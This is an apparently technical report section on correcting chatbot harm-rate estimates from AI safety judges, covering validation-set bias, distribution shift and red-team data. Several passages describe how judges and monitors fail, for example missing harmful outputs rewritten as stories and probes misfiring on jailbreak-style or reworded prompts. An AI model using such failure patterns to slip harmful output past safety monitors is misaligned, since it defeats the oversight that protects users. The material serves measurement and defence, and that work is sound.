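González and colleagues tested how these differences affect the correction by estimating the share of positive reviews among Amazon reviews of books and electronics. When they changed only that share between training and test data, by 50 percentage points, the raw count was off by about 17 points on average and the corrected count by about 9. Most of the correction's worst failures came from training sets with very few examples of one class, which made the estimated error rates unreliable.

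They then changed the case mix. Two thirds of the positive reviews in the training data were about books, and in the test data they added or removed only positive book reviews. The corrected estimates got worse, but the raw count got better because its errors partly cancelled. The raw count tends to be too high when positive reviews are rare, but most of the positive reviews left in those samples were about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and this lowered the count. González and colleagues conclude that a correction can do harm when the case mix changes, and that there is no general way to tell from the data which kind of change has happened.

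### Two stability assumptions

Reusing old labels on new data requires assuming that something has stayed the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two such assumptions for classifiers that give each item a score between 0 and 1. The first is stable class-conditional densities, meaning that the scores of truly positive items have the same distribution in the old and new data, as do those of truly negative items. The second is a stable calibration curve, meaning that an item with a given score is as likely to be positive in the new data as in the old. For a judge with only two verdicts, the first assumption means stable sensitivity and specificity, and the second means a stable P(truth | flag).

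Wu and Resnick link each assumption to the direction of causation between text and label. In product reviews, the label causes the text, because a buyer already likes or dislikes the product before writing the review. If more buyers come to like it, there will be more favourable reviews, but favourable reviews should read much as they did before, so the class-conditional densities are stable. In toxicity labelling, the text causes the label, because readers decide whether a comment is toxic by reading it. If people start writing different comments, readers should still judge any particular comment the same way.

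Harm labels mostly fit the second description, since a labeller reads an output and applies a policy to it. But P(truth | flag) can change even when the link between text and label is stable, because a judge gives the same verdict to many different texts. If it flags both recipes for explosives and articles about the history of explosives, and the share of history articles in the traffic grows, a flag becomes less reliable even though each text would still get the same label.

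*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives an example of how large this effect can be. In the old data, 30% of cases are positive. The scores of positive cases follow a bell curve centred on 1.5, and those of negative cases follow one centred on 0. In the new data, scores centre on 2.5, while the chance of being positive at any exact score is unchanged. About 76% of the new cases are then positive. A developer who turns each score into a yes-or-no verdict, with the cut-off halfway between the two old curves, and reuses the old P(truth | flag) would estimate about 56%. A prevalence shift does not cause this error. If the texts within each class are the same as before, so are the sensitivity and specificity of any judge that sees only the text.

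Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when a researcher picks the wrong assumption. For both a strong and a weak classifier, they generated data in which one of the two assumptions held, then estimated the positive rate in new data under each assumption.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True rate | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
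| Class-conditional densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class-conditional densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it was off by 36 to 65 points, compared with 3 to 7 for the strong classifier. The 98% comes from a classifier that gave positive and negative items almost the same scores. Scores were higher in the new data, and if the densities had been stable, only a huge rise in the positive rate could have explained the increase. A perfect classifier would not have this problem because it makes no errors, whatever the mix of cases.

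These simulations had positive rates between 20% and 60%, though. When harm is rare, a judge that looks strong can still be badly wrong. Suppose the developer in the running example measured everything correctly on a random sample of past traffic, and the traffic then changed in one of two ways:

| Change in traffic | True harm rate | Estimate from old P(flag given truth) | Estimate from old P(truth given flag) |
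|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate halves, same mix within each class | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| Sensitive topics grow from 2% to 10% of traffic | 0.43% | 1.05% | 0.46% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is exact for the prevalence shift. But when sensitive topics become more common, the correction gives more than twice the true rate, because many more of the harmless outputs look suspicious, which triples the judge's false-positive rate. Using P(truth | flag) works well in that case only because flags happen to be about equally reliable in both kinds of traffic (46% are correct in ordinary traffic and 38% on sensitive topics). With other invented numbers, this method could also have done badly.

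The choice of assumption also matters in real data. Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They used Perspective API, a classifier that scores text for toxicity, and crowdworkers' labels for about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. The two assumptions gave estimates that differed by much more than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under stable densities but more toxic under a stable curve.

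In May 2022, Perspective API began giving many comments lower scores. Estimates that assumed stable densities immediately fell sharply, while those that assumed a stable curve barely moved. Wu and Resnick think it unlikely that people suddenly became more polite, so they take this as a reason to prefer the stable curve for this task. For other projects, they suggest a similar check: running two independent classifiers and seeing which assumption makes their estimates agree. This check cannot rule out an error that both classifiers share, such as two judges both missing harm in long, innocuous-looking answers.

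### Lee and colleagues on distribution shift

Lee and colleagues claim that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased when the validation set and the traffic have different distributions, while other corrections do not. When the judge from the 700-output table flags 3.76% of traffic, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true harm rate of 2%. Prediction-powered inference adds the validation set's mean error of 1.4 points (20 misses minus 10 false alarms, divided by 700) and gives 5.2%. Using the validation set's P(truth | flag) gives 7.3%. Both estimates are too high because harm is much more common in the validation set than in the traffic.

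This is useful because developers often deliberately add extra harmful outputs to a validation set. But the claim assumes that P(flag | truth) is the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers usually run the same judge with the same prompting strategy on both. That keeps d(x), the judge's chance of flagging a given output, the same, but sensitivity and specificity also depend on the case mix. The claim therefore holds for a prevalence shift, where *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) had already shown that the correction recovers the true rate, but not for a change of case mix.

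Lee and colleagues support the claim with a simulation in which half of the test answers are correct and the share of correct answers in the validation set varies from 25% to 75%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are set to be the same for both sets, so the simulation cannot test whether they stay the same in practice.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the claim on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with their own method, which calibrates a judge's continuous score against a small set of more expensive labels. Both methods were used to estimate the first answer's win rate, which was about 51%. When they varied that rate in the validation set between 30% and 70%, the average size of the Rogan–Gladen correction's bias stayed below 0.007, while their own method's bias ranged from −0.14 to +0.14. The result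 is more convincing because it went against their own method, which was the more accurate of the two when the validation and test data matched.

However, Landesberg and Narayan varied only the class balance. As González and colleagues explain, the usual way to do this is to draw more or fewer examples at random from a class, which changes how common the class is but not what it contains. The experiment therefore tests a prevalence shift, not a spectrum effect. It also provides little evidence about rare harm, because a bias of 0.7 percentage points is small next to a rate of 51% but more than three times the harm rate in the running example.

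Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their premise may fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two sets. They suggest the weaker premise that sensitivity and specificity are stable among outputs that share such a feature. A developer could then, for example, measure error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group's flagged rate and combine the results. González and colleagues likewise explain that a change of case mix becomes a set of prevalence shifts once the hidden groups are known.

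In the running example, the judge flags 0.186% of ordinary outputs, which corrects to a harm rate of 0.143% using the error rates for ordinary traffic. It flags 7.82% of outputs on sensitive topics, which corrects to 3% using the error rates for that group. Weighting the two harm rates by each group's share of traffic (98% and 2%) gives the true overall rate of 0.2%, whatever proportions the developer used to build the validation set. In practice, the developer would have to know which features matter, be able to identify them in unlabelled traffic, and find enough harmful examples in each group. Any difference in case mix within a group would still bias the result.

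### How large the error is

When the premise fails, simple algebra gives the size of the error. Write Se_d and Sp_d for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on deployment traffic, and Se_v and Sp_v for the values from the validation set. The traffic determines the flagged rate:

p = θ·Se_d + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_d)

The developer corrects it with the validation figures:

estimate = (p + Sp_v − 1) / J_v, where J_v = Se_v + Sp_v − 1

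Substituting the expression for p and subtracting the true rate θ gives:

bias = [θ(Se_d − Se_v) + (1 − θ)(Sp_v − Sp_d)] / J_v

The bias is zero if both error rates carry over or if the two terms happen to cancel. If the harmful outputs in the validation set are easier to recognise than those in the traffic, Se_v is too high and the estimate is too low. If the harmless outputs are easier to recognise, Sp_v is too high and the estimate is too high. Dividing by J_v amplifies any mismatch, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the effect can become severe for a judge with a low J.

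When harm is rare, an error in specificity matters far more than an equal error in sensitivity, because the formula multiplies the specificity error by 1 − θ and the sensitivity error by θ. At a harm rate of 0.2%, the judge evaluates 499 harmless outputs for every harmful one, so even a small change in how often it flags harmless outputs can greatly change the number of flags. One percentage point of error in specificity therefore matters as much as 499 points of error in sensitivity. Sensitivity cannot be wrong by more than 100 points, so a specificity error of just over 0.2 points outweighs the largest possible error in sensitivity.

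Suppose the developer wants the bias to be at most a tenth of that 0.2% harm rate, and J_v is 0.9. The sensitivity figure can then be wrong by 9 percentage points if specificity carries over exactly, but the specificity figure can be wrong by only 0.018 points if sensitivity carries over exactly. That is 18 extra false alarms per 100,000 harmless outputs. In the self-harm category that Williams and colleagues measured, the judge flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000, so a difference of even one false alarm per 100,000 would be more than a quarter of the flagged rate.

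More traffic does not reduce the bias, because the formula does not include the number of outputs. More traffic only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, as do extra labels from the same validation source.

### The running example corrected

In the running example, the flagged rate is 0.338% and the true harm rate is 0.2%. With the validation set's sensitivity of 0.912 and false-positive rate of 2.55%, the correction is:

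estimate = (0.00338 − 0.0255) / (0.912 − 0.0255) = −0.025

The corrected harm rate is −2.5%, which the developer would normally report as zero, although 0.2% of outputs are harmful. The table shows the two parts of the bias, in percentage points, for this validation set and two others.

| Validation set | Bias from sensitivity | Bias from specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case mix as the traffic | 0 | 0 | 0.20% |
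| 80% of harmful and 50% of harmless outputs from sensitive topics | −0.04 | −2.65 | −2.5% |
| Blatant harm and ordinary harmless outputs only | −0.06 | +0.10 | 0.24% |

Nearly all of the error in the −2.5% estimate comes from specificity. The mismatch in sensitivity is large but contributes only 0.04 points. If only the sensitivity were wrong, the estimate would be 0.16%, which is too low but still useful. With 200 harmful and 500 harmless validation outputs, the whole 95% confidence interval around the −2.5% estimate would be below zero, so clipping it at zero would produce an apparently certain estimate of no harm.

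The validation set in the last row contains only easy cases, on which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ransohoff and Feinstein criticised this design in medicine, but here it gives an estimate of 0.24%, close to the true rate, because two errors partly cancel. The overstated sensitivity lowers the estimate, and the overstated specificity raises it by somewhat more.

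The cancellation depends on the harm rate. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot so that the true harm rate falls by 90%, to 0.02%, with the same mix of cases within each class. The part of the bias that comes from sensitivity shrinks in proportion to the harm rate, but the part from specificity stays at about 0.10 percentage points. The corrected harm rate is now 0.11%, more than five times the true rate, so the developer would report that harm had fallen by about half.

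## How curated and red-team validation sets misstate error rates

Developers rarely draw a validation set at random from traffic. At a harm rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about two harmful ones, too few to measure sensitivity. So developers pick clear examples by hand, borrow public benchmarks, generate cases with a language model, or collect outputs from red teams, which are people or programs that try to provoke harmful answers. Some label outputs that a judge has already flagged. Each method produces its own case mix, and a developer can often predict whether it will raise or lower the measured sensitivity and specificity.

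### Clear examples of both classes

Medical researchers often recruit sick patients and healthy people separately, which they call a case–control design. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe the extreme version as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". Ransohoff and Feinstein criticised this design for overstating both sensitivity and specificity. In the BNP study of breathless emergency patients, 72 of the 842 patients without acute heart failure had a chronic heart condition that also raises BNP. Excluding them would have raised specificity from 76% to about 82%.

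Two large reviews have estimated the size of this effect using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

DOR = [Se / (1 − Se)] / [(1 − Sp) / Sp]

A 1999 analysis of 218 test evaluations found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the inflation affected both error rates equally, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would appear to have 87% sensitivity and 94% specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites the threefold figure and warns that the same design can inflate the measured performance of medical AI.

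A 2006 analysis of 487 studies estimated a 4.9-fold inflation for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37 because only five studies had used that design. The five came from two meta-analyses, one of a blood test for bacterial infection, where the overestimate was severe, and one of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, where it was much smaller.

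Later evidence is mixed. In *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, which covers 308 studies, the odds ratio was if anything lower where patient selection was questionable (0.74 times as high, interval 0.36 to 1.51), but questionable selection can mean many things besides easy controls. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, and dropping the four with obvious control groups barely changed the results. That test looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium, which few other illnesses could imitate. An AI judge faces many more look-alikes, so easy controls probably inflate its measured accuracy more.

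A developer can safely use equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, provided that each set is drawn at random from the outputs of that class in deployment traffic. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. They repeatedly drew samples with between one and four unaffected patients for each affected one, and the accuracy estimates stayed very close to those for the full group because random sampling within each class had preserved the case mix.

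### Hard negatives

Some developers instead fill the harmless half of the set with hard negatives. Over-refusal benchmarks are a convenient source because they consist of innocent requests that a chatbot might wrongly refuse. General safety benchmarks include such items too. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the WildGuard benchmark mixes synthetic and adversarial prompts with harmless prompts that contain sensitive keywords. Specificity measured on such a mixture is an average weighted by how common each kind of harmless prompt is in the benchmark, rather than in a chatbot's traffic.

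A judge can score much worse when the harmless examples in its validation set are hard negatives rather than ordinary ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guardrails, classifiers that screen the prompts users send, on the same harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones. With ordinary harmless prompts, two text guardrails had a Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) of 0.87 and 0.80. With deliberately difficult ones, J fell to 0.22 and 0.71. Because the harmful prompts were the same, the false-positive rate must have risen by 65 percentage points for one guardrail and 9 for the other. The effect of hard negatives therefore depends on the judge, so a developer cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment.

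Harmless questions can be hard for a classifier to judge even without alarming wording. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests and answers. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. The classifiers refused only a small share of traffic from ordinary users, few of whom ask about advanced chemistry.

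A hard validation set is conservative for a developer who wants to avoid exaggerating the judge's accuracy. Kohn and colleagues point out that a biased study can still be informative when the direction of the bias is known. If a judge rarely flags hard negatives, it will probably flag ordinary harmless outputs even less often.

But a hard set leads the developer to report too little harm after correction, because its inflated false-positive rate makes the correction subtract too much. In the running example, if the harmful half of the validation set matches the traffic perfectly and the harmless half comes entirely from sensitive topics, the corrected harm rate is −7.0%.

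A much smaller mismatch may be more dangerous, because the result looks plausible. Sensitive topics account for about 2% of the harmless outputs in the running example's traffic. If the validation set's share is 4%, the measured false-positive rate is 0.296% instead of 0.195%. Even if everything else is right, the corrected harm rate is then 0.06%, less than a third of the true 0.2%.

### Red-team outputs and synthetic cases

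Red-team outputs can make a judge's measured sensitivity higher or lower than its sensitivity on deployment traffic. Red teams often ask directly for something dangerous, and an answer that complies may be easier to detect than the harm in everyday conversations because it is more blatant. But some red-team methods disguise the request, and the judge may miss the answer if it is disguised too.

A safety classifier's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the choice of red-team set. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 48 of 50 harmful outputs (96%) in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), but only 13 of 19 harmful responses (68%) to a benchmark of disguised requests in *SafeKey* (2025). With only 19 cases, the sensitivity in the second test could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 85%.

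When harm is rare, this uncertainty about sensitivity has a limited effect on the estimated harm rate, as long as the harmless outputs are a random sample of traffic. In the running example, the estimates would be wrong, but not wildly so. A developer whose red-team outputs are all blatant would measure a sensitivity of 0.99 and report a harm rate of 0.14%. If the judge caught only half of the red-team outputs, the corrected rate would be 0.29%.

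Taking the harmless outputs from the red team as well is much riskier. Many are failed attacks. Some of these are plain refusals, which are easy for a judge to classify, but others discuss a dangerous subject without giving real help. Llama Guard 3 flagged 12% of the harmless outputs in *Know Thy Judge*. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) ran the same classifier on replies to five sets of ordinary questions, mostly about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It flagged an average of 0.07% of the replies, and none in three of the five sets. Real traffic is more varied than these sets, so the classifier's false-positive rate there may be higher. But if the rate were 0.07%, and 0.2% of the traffic were harmful, a developer who used the error rates from *Know Thy Judge* to correct the share of flagged outputs would get a harm rate of about −14%.

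Eiras and colleagues also tested whether the style of an output affects a judge when its content stays the same. They took 100 outputs from a public benchmark, half harmful and half harmless by the majority vote of three people, and ran four open-source judges on them. Then they had a language model rewrite every output as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Fresh human labels agreed with the original ones for at least 99% of the outputs in each style, so the rewriting had hardly changed what people considered harmful. The story style affected the judges most:

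| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 0.24, or 12 more missed outputs out of 50, which is hard to attribute to chance, but some of the other changes involved only one to four outputs. Llama Guard 3's miss rate moved in the opposite direction from the other three judges' rates, so even a single change of style doesn't affect all judges the same way. The bullet-point style made little difference to any of them.

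The fall in the false-positive rate from 0.22 to 0.14 looks minor, but it may be the most important change in that table when estimating a harm rate. Suppose a developer validated the HarmBench classifier on the original outputs and then used it on traffic written like the stories, with 0.2% of that traffic harmful. By the bias formula, the fall in the false-positive rate would lower the corrected harm rate by about 12 percentage points, while the big rise in the miss rate would lower it by only 0.07 points. The 12-point figure is very uncertain because the fall in the false-positive rate rests on only four outputs.

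Synthetic cases reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the instructions for generating them. A model asked for a harmful answer about drugs will probably write one about little else, which is easier to recognise than a dangerous dose buried in travel advice, so measured sensitivity is too high. Measured specificity will be too high if the developer asks for everyday harmless outputs, and too low if the developer asks for harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones. Labels taken from the instructions can also be wrong if nobody reads the outputs. For example, a generator asked for a harmful output may write one mild enough to be harmless, which is still labelled harmful.

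### Outputs labelled because a judge flagged them

Labelling only the outputs that the judge flags saves a lot of work, because almost everything else is harmless, but it distorts the judge's measured error rates. Kohn and colleagues call the medical version partial verification bias, and give the example of a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis and a specificity of 5%. Surgeons seldom operated on children without that pain, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis.

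Suppose people label a share r₁ of the flagged outputs and a share r₀ of the unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group. The developer will measure:

Sensitivity = Se·r₁ / [Se·r₁ + (1 − Se)·r₀]

False-positive rate = (1 − Sp)·r₁ / [(1 − Sp)·r₁ + Sp·r₀]

Measured sensitivity and specificity are both correct if people label the same share of flagged outputs (r₁) as of unflagged outputs (r₀). If they label a larger share of the flagged outputs, measured sensitivity is too high and measured specificity is too low. If they label only flagged outputs, measured sensitivity is 100% and measured specificity is 0%. Youden's J is then zero and the correction fails.

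Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs greatly distorts the measured error rates. In the running example, 500 flagged outputs would include about 212 harmful and 288 harmless ones, while 500 unflagged outputs would probably include no harmful ones. The developer would measure a sensitivity close to 100% and a false-positive rate of 37%, nearly 200 times the true rate. Correcting the harm rate with these figures would give −57%. The 1,000 labels are still useful, because sampling by verdict preserves P(truth | flag), and weighting the labels by how common each verdict is gives an unbiased harm rate.

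Sets of real conversations can have the same selection problem. *SafeKey* tested chatbots on 370 WildChat conversations, made up of the 100 that scored highest in each category of a moderation classifier. This is a reasonable way to find difficult prompts for a chatbot, but if a developer validated a judge on such a set, the harmful conversations would be the most obvious ones by the classifier's scores, and the harmless ones would be its most confident false alarms.

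The table gives the usual direction of each error. For the running example, it assumes that hard negatives and the harmless red-team outputs all come from sensitive topics.

| Validation set | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Corrected harm rate (true rate 0.20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples of both classes | Too high | Too high | 0.24% |
| Red-team harmful outputs, random harmless traffic | Either direction | About right | 0.14% to 0.29% |
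| Blatant red-team harm, harmless red-team outputs | Too high | Usually too low | −5.0% |
| Representative harmful outputs, hard negatives | About right | Too low | −7.0% |
| Synthetic cases | Often too high | Either direction | Either direction |
| Equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs | Too high | Too low | −57% |
| Only outputs that this judge flagged | 100% | 0% | Undefined |
| Only outputs that another judge flagged | Usually too high | Too low | Usually too low |

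### Why judges scored near chance on red-team outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests, but selection by another judge affects how to interpret that result. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open-weight models in five ways, ranging from asking directly to searching automatically for wording that works. People rated the outputs from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four judges.

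The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, balanced so that every combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On a balanced set, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so J was 0.14 or 0.06. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the category of harm. When the researchers asked directly for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified about 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing a judge's threshold did not solve the problem, because its scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones.

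Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total, 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports fewer outputs at higher harm ratings. The introduction mentions 6,442 labels, but the paper's two batches add up to 6,642.

A bigger issue is that people labelled only the attack outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers explain that most attacks fail, so labelling unflagged outputs would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. As a result, every harmless output in the data is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The easy harmless outputs, which all the judges would probably have got right, are missing.

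An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose attacks produce 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. A first judge flags 440 of the harmful outputs and 1,560 of the harmless ones, so 22% of its flags are correct, as in the paper. A second judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 80% of the harmless outputs that the first judge wrongly flagged, but only 1% of the other harmless ones.

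On a balanced sample of the first judge's flags, the second judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 20%, for an accuracy of 55%. On a balanced sample of all the attack outputs, its specificity is 86% and its accuracy is 88%.

The example assumes that different judges make many of the same mistakes, which the paper's evidence supports. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, it would have stayed at about 54%. So the near-chance result describes a hard subset of red-team outputs. The judges' accuracy on all red-team outputs was probably higher, but the data cannot show by how much.

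Studies without this filter found better agreement. In *SafeKey*, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 92% of 100 responses to two attack benchmarks. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a GPT-5.2 judge agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 outputs from single-message attacks, though much of that agreement may be on easy refusals. They agreed on only 62.1% of 290 outputs from attacks spread over several messages when the GPT-5.2 judge counted only full compliance as harmful, and on 77.9% when it also counted partial compliance. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since two judges may make the same mistakes. But the multi-message results suggest that some red-team outputs are hard to judge even without the StrongREJECT filter.

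*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more convincing about the attacks themselves. If the counts are right, people considered 78% of the labelled StrongREJECT flags harmless. One of the attacks generates many answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, so it collects the judge's false positives as well as real harm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. A validation set made from such an attack's successes would contain unusually many of the judge's mistakes.

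### Setting a threshold on one kind of harmless case

Many classifiers produce a score and flag a case when its score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. Developers often set this threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms on a set of harmless cases. The choice of harmless cases then affects which cases the classifier flags, as well as its measured specificity.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They studied monitors that classify user prompts as harmful or harmless, some by reading the internal activations of the model that receives the prompt. For each of 15 models, they set a monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then checked whether the monitor caught more harmful prompts than the model refused.

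In 300 of their harmless test prompts, an innocent request came in the kind of wrapping people use to get around safety rules. In the other 236, a model had replaced one or two words of an ordinary request to make it sound violent or criminal. The table shows how much larger a share of harmful prompts two of the monitors caught than the models' own refusals did, in percentage points (medians over the 15 models). The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, here with 2,000 examples of each class.

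| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Linear probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | −2 | +7 |
| Jailbreak-style only | −8 | +6 |
| Alarming words only | +47 | +3 |

A developer who tested only on the alarming prompts would conclude that the probe was far better than the models' own refusals, while one who tested only on the jailbreak-style prompts would conclude that it was worse. The probe was trained on over-refusal benchmarks, which contain many alarming but harmless requests, so it rarely flagged those, which allowed a low threshold. At that threshold, it flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, while the models refused 4% of them.

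Tests on familiar data did not reveal this. On held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was at least 0.998 for every activation monitor and 1.000 for Llama Guard 3. On the reworded prompts, it was about 0.81 for both the linear probe and Llama Guard 3.

Mishra and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on hard harmless data, which is sensible for a developer who wants to avoid blocking unusual but innocent users. However, the false-positive rate on that data is not suitable for correcting a harm rate. For that, the developer needs to know how often the monitor, at the chosen threshold, flags the harmless prompts that people actually send.

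### Benchmarks and user traffic

The most direct test would measure one judge's sensitivity and specificity on a benchmark and again on a random, human-labelled sample of user traffic. Very few studies come close, even among those from 2025 and 2026. Random samples contain little harmful content, and companies seldom publish labelled user conversations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) has one of the most useful validation designs. The researchers built classifiers (probes) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very similar to legitimate security work. They report separate false-positive rates for ordinary prompts (including anonymised user traffic), hard negatives, and random traffic with very long inputs. They also report separate miss rates for short attacks, long attacks, conversations with several turns, and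 red-team prompts. Probes trained only on short inputs did not work reliably on long ones. A developer could at least choose the most relevant of these rates, whereas a single average would hide the differences.

Other studies use real data but address a different question. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a guardrail on public benchmarks and on examples of six new threats from production traffic. It reports F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one score and depends on how common harm is in the test set. A developer therefore cannot use it in the Rogan–Gladen correction. *RealHarm* (2025) tests ten moderation systems on documented failures of deployed chatbots. Its harmless examples pair potentially problematic user messages with safe replies, so they are closer to hard negatives than to typical conversations.

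Different labelling standards, rather than a different case mix, may explain why a judge does worse on real conversations than on a benchmark. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained classifiers on one dataset and found that they scored lower on ToxicChat, which contains real user messages, and on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Part of the gap came from differences in labelling. For example, the classifiers flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat's labellers had considered harmless. To measure a spectrum effect, researchers would have to label the benchmark and the traffic under the same policy.

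A developer can find an upper limit on a judge's false-positive rate on traffic without labeling any of that traffic. Every false alarm is a flag, so the false-positive rate is at most the flagged rate divided by the harmless share, p/(1 − θ). When harm is rare, this limit is almost the same as the flagged rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports how often its classifiers refused production traffic in the first week after deployment. That rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, but it still limits how high the false-positive rate could have been. For self-harm in GPT-5.4's traffic, the flagged rate limits the false-positive rate of OpenAI's judge to about 3.7 per 100,000, even if the judge's rate on a benchmark is higher.

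In the running example, the limit is 0.34%. This rules out the 2.55% from the original validation set, but not the 0.296% from the set with slightly too many sensitive topics, which led to a corrected harm rate of 0.06%.

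## Applying old error rates to a new model's outputs

Even a validation set drawn at random from last month's traffic measures the judge's accuracy only on outputs from the model that wrote that traffic. When the developer releases a new model, the human labels on the old outputs are still correct, but the judge now classifies different text. The developer can reuse the sensitivity and specificity measured on the old outputs or pay people to label the new model's outputs.

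The old error rates can be reused if the new model misbehaves more or less often than the old one but in the same ways, because only the prevalence has changed. Reuse fails if the outputs within a class change. Suppose, in the running example, that the new model's harm rate is still 0.2%, but it refuses fewer questions about drugs and weapons and gives careful, safe answers instead. The judge wrongly flags these answers more often than refusals, so its false-positive rate on sensitive topics rises from 5% to 8%. The old error rates would then give an estimated harm rate of 0.28%, and the developer would report that harm had risen by about 40%.

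The harmful outputs can change too. Suppose safety training removes 90% of the harm on sensitive topics, where it tends to be explicit, but none of the harm in ordinary traffic. The harm rate then falls by 27%, to 0.146%. The remaining harm is harder to recognise, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 72% to 62%. A developer who still used the old error rates would report a harm rate of 0.129%, a fall of about 35%.

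### Why a new model can be harder to judge

Style alone can change a judge's error rates. When Eiras and colleagues had harmful outputs rewritten as stories, one judge's miss rate tripled. A new model that writes in a different style could have the same effect.

The length of an output may also affect a judge's accuracy, especially for AI agents, which can take dozens of steps to finish a task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at web tasks with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful attempts among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause of this drop, since harder tasks probably take more steps. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using error rates from the other agents,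 the corrected rates were off by between −19 and +10 percentage points.

A judge may also favour text from its own model or a related one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) names this self-preference and family-preference as a threat to comparisons between models. It can happen even if the judge isn't told which model wrote an output, because the style may be enough to cause it. In that case d(x), the judge's chance of flagging a given text, stays the same, but the new model writes texts for which d is higher or lower.

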